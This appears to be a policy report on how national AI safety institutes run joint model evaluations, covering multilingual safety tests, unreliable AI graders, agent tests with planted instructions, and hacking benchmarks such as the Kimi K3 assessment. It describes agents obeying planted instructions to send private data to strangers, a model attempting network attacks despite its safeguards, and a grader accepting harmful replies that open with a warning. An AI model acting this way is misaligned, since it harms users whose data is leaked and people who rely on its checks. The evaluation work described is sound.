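People debugging this way tend to look for errors while their scores disagree and stop once they match, so a mistake that all three teams shared would have gone undetected. The institutes discussed registering their plans before future tests, which would help with this.

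On reading comprehension, the differences were deliberate. The UK used basic instructions and no examples, and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US gave no examples, but it asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent more time on detailed instructions, and got 82.7. (These are F1 scores, which combine how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes.)

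All of these scores are valid, but they are useful for different purposes. An official who wants to know what the model can do needs something like the American figure, while a department whose staff will type plain questions should probably expect a score closer to the British one. A joint protocol therefore has to fix the prompt or report the range of scores.

### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

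For the next exercise, the institutes agreed on more in advance. For the hacking tests, they used UK AISI's Inspect software and fixed the randomness setting, a limit of 100 messages and ten attempts per task beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time afterwards.

The language tests were harder to standardise. Singapore ran them in all ten languages, and the other institutes supplied translations and native speakers to judge the replies. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards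 were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English.

A third model graded the same replies. It disagreed with human graders on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese replies, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones, but on 5 per cent or less in four of the ten languages. In the most common disagreement, the model accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

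An AI grader can agree with people on most replies and still miss many of the bad ones. Japan's institute examined 400 Japanese replies from one model, and people judged 81 of them unacceptable. The AI grader caught 41 of these and raised no false alarms. It therefore agreed with people on 90 per cent of the replies, but it would have put the share of unacceptable replies at about 10 per cent instead of 20. For the other model, it caught only 11 of 30 unacceptable replies. Before two institutes compare scores from an AI grader, they should check what share of the bad replies it finds in each language.

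French and English reviewers also sometimes judged much the same reply differently, because one thought it gave usable instructions and the other didn't. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer tested misuse. Still, more than 80 per cent of the differences between English and other languages came from the model's replies rather than from who judged them.

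Anyone repeating the exercise would also need the exact model versions. Vij and colleagues say that both models have 20 to 30 billion parameters, which is right for Gemma 2 but not for Mistral Large, whose open-weight versions have 123 billion.

### Agents: more settings to agree on

The July 2025 exercise gave agents simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless, but a file or website contained a planted instruction to send private data to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average across languages, the agents behaved safely in only about 46 per cent of tasks with Model A and 23 per cent with Model B.

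An agent that refused a harmless request was not counted as acting "safely", but an agent could pass because it was incompetent. Both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's team suspects this was mainly because they were worse at following instructions and running tools in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

Translation caused some of the failures. The institutes translated about 1,000 tools as well as 1,200 tasks, and if they changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working. Some changes were deliberate. For example, Singapore replaced M-Pesa, a mobile payment service mentioned in Kenya's fraud tasks, with Airtel Money in the Hindi version. This made the test more realistic for Hindi speakers but slightly different from the original.

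Even the institutes' summaries differ. Canada's section of the report gives Model A's English pass rate as 57.1 per cent, and France's gives 60. Perhaps one team left out tasks that the reviewers couldn't classify. A protocol has to specify which tasks count in the denominator, because with only 156 tasks per language, excluding a few can change the pass rate.

#### The same temperature, different behaviour

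In the hacking part of the exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia each changed one setting at a time. They found that the same value of a setting can affect two models differently. When testers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on one set of puzzles fell by about 39 per cent, while Model F's barely changed. But F, unlike E, also had two other settings that ruled out unlikely words, which limited how much the higher temperature could affect it. The report's summary swaps the two models and attributes the drop in accuracy to F.

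Changes to the prompt mattered less. On the same puzzles, Model E solved 67.5 per cent with the basic prompt and 62.0 per cent when the prompt asked for more reasoning. The wider statistical analysis found no significant effect from prompts. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million also barely improved results, but that finding is out of date, since UK AISI's later work shows that newer models benefit from much higher limits.

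Some of the puzzles were faulty. One told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, so both models failed it every time.

A second institute that ran the same files would have reproduced these failures. Agreement between two teams therefore shows that they followed the same method, but not that the method measures the right thing. The institutes would learn more if one of them sometimes wrote its own version of a test, working from the same description of what the test should measure.

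### Britain and America test Kimi K3

The UK and US bodies have worked together more closely than other members of the network. Under an April 2024 agreement, they were to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. UK AISI lists two joint pre-release tests from the end of that year, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

In 2026 they tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. NIST published the joint assessment a week later, before the model's weights were due to become public. The centre's own assessment of GLM-5.2 had taken 31 days to appear, but it was much broader.

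Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome. It did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting these attacks.

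An official could use this to judge how soon freely available models will be able to attack small, poorly defended networks. It is less useful as evidence of reproducibility, because NIST does not say which institute ran which test. Since The Last Ones is British and the US centre had already used ExploitBench on GLM-5.2, the two institutes may have divided the work, in which case neither checked the other's numbers.

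GLM-5.2's ExploitBench scores are a small example of why a check would be worthwhile. The model scored 21.4 per cent in the US centre's July assessment and 24 per cent in the joint assessment. NIST doesn't explain the difference, which could easily be due to chance, as the test has 41 tasks, or to a change in settings.

### Agreements with Australia and Germany

On 25 May 2026, UK AISI announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to work on best practice in evaluation and share research findings. On 30 June, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on developing advanced AI safely and understanding its risks. Germany has no seat of its own in the network, where the EU represents it, so the statement gives UK AISI a direct link to another large European government.

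As UK AISI summarises them, the two agreements commit the partners to less than the American agreement did. Neither summary mentions sharing access to models. Without that access, a partner can help design a test of an unreleased model but can't repeat the test.

### What a small institute can do

Most members could not run a testing service like UK AISI's. The Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* gives the budget of Canada's institute as CA$50 million over five years. At an assumed US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar, that is about US$7.2 million a year, a twelfth of UK AISI's budget. At IFP's cost per person, that amount would pay for about 20 specialists and leave nothing for computing. The July 2025 exercise was the network's largest yet, and its report lists 70 contributors from nine institutes, an average of about eight each.

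A team of eight can still do useful work on a narrow subject. Judging both agents in one language meant reading 312 transcripts, which at 15 minutes each would take one person 78 hours, or about two working weeks. UK AISI would struggle to do the same for Swahili or Telugu without outside help, however many engineers it had.

Repeating other institutes' tests is also affordable. Running UK AISI's large set of hacking tasks on one model costs about $23,000, so a small institute that did this every month with a different open-weight model would spend $276,000 a year, about 4 per cent of the Canadian institute's budget. The institute would need people who can debug the results, but not a team to invent new tests.

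The members have begun to divide the work by subject. UK AISI has led the hacking tests and Singapore the language tests. In July 2026, AISI described three new guides by other members: Singapore's on testing whole applications, Canada's on what testers should publish, and France's on what to do when resources are short. France advises testers to work out first which decision a test will inform, then start with a quick check and go deeper only if it finds something. Singapore AISI's follow-up to the 2025 exercise, *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, looks at agents that leak data during ordinary work without being attacked.

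Dividing the work would also save developers effort by reducing the number of requests for access to their models. At their autumn 2026 pace, three leading developers would release about 89 models in a year. If all ten members asked to test each model, the developers would face about 890 requests. If one institute took the lead on each model and another repeated one test in five, there would be about 107, and governments would still have some independent checks.

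### Secrecy, trust and the United States

The joint exercises have used models that were already available and mostly public test questions, which avoids the hardest part of this plan, sharing tests for weapons or hacking skills. Giving those questions to nine other institutes creates nine more places they could leak from. Canada's guide recommends as much openness as possible but would still withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. That is sensible, but institutes will then find it hardest to check one another on the tests where a mistake matters most. They could send a visiting expert to watch a run, or let a partner submit a model for testing without seeing the questions.

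The network has also been more secretive than it needed to be. Seah and colleagues do not name any of the models in the 2025 agent exercise, so nobody outside the network can repeat it. Vij and colleagues name their two models but do not say which model got which score. Withholding these details probably made it easier for governments to publish together, but it limits what others can do with the results.

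Specialisation also makes each country depend on the others' judgement. A French minister might accept a British score for a model's hacking ability but hesitate over an American finding about an American model, because the US centre's mandate includes opposing foreign rules that burden American companies.

People doubted the US commitment to the network from the beginning. In the week after the launch, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) raised concerns about the future of the US institute. The US then took no official part in the July 2025 exercise, although the testers used hacking tasks that the US centre had adapted. But the US has not left the network. NIST published a list of the network's key practices early in 2026, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed in July.

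The US therefore seems willing to cooperate on methods and on Chinese models, but less willing to share access to unreleased American models. Despite a 2024 agreement to share that access, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to keep new models from UK AISI. If smaller countries rely on Britain to test frontier models' hacking abilities, a decision in Washington could cut off their results as well.
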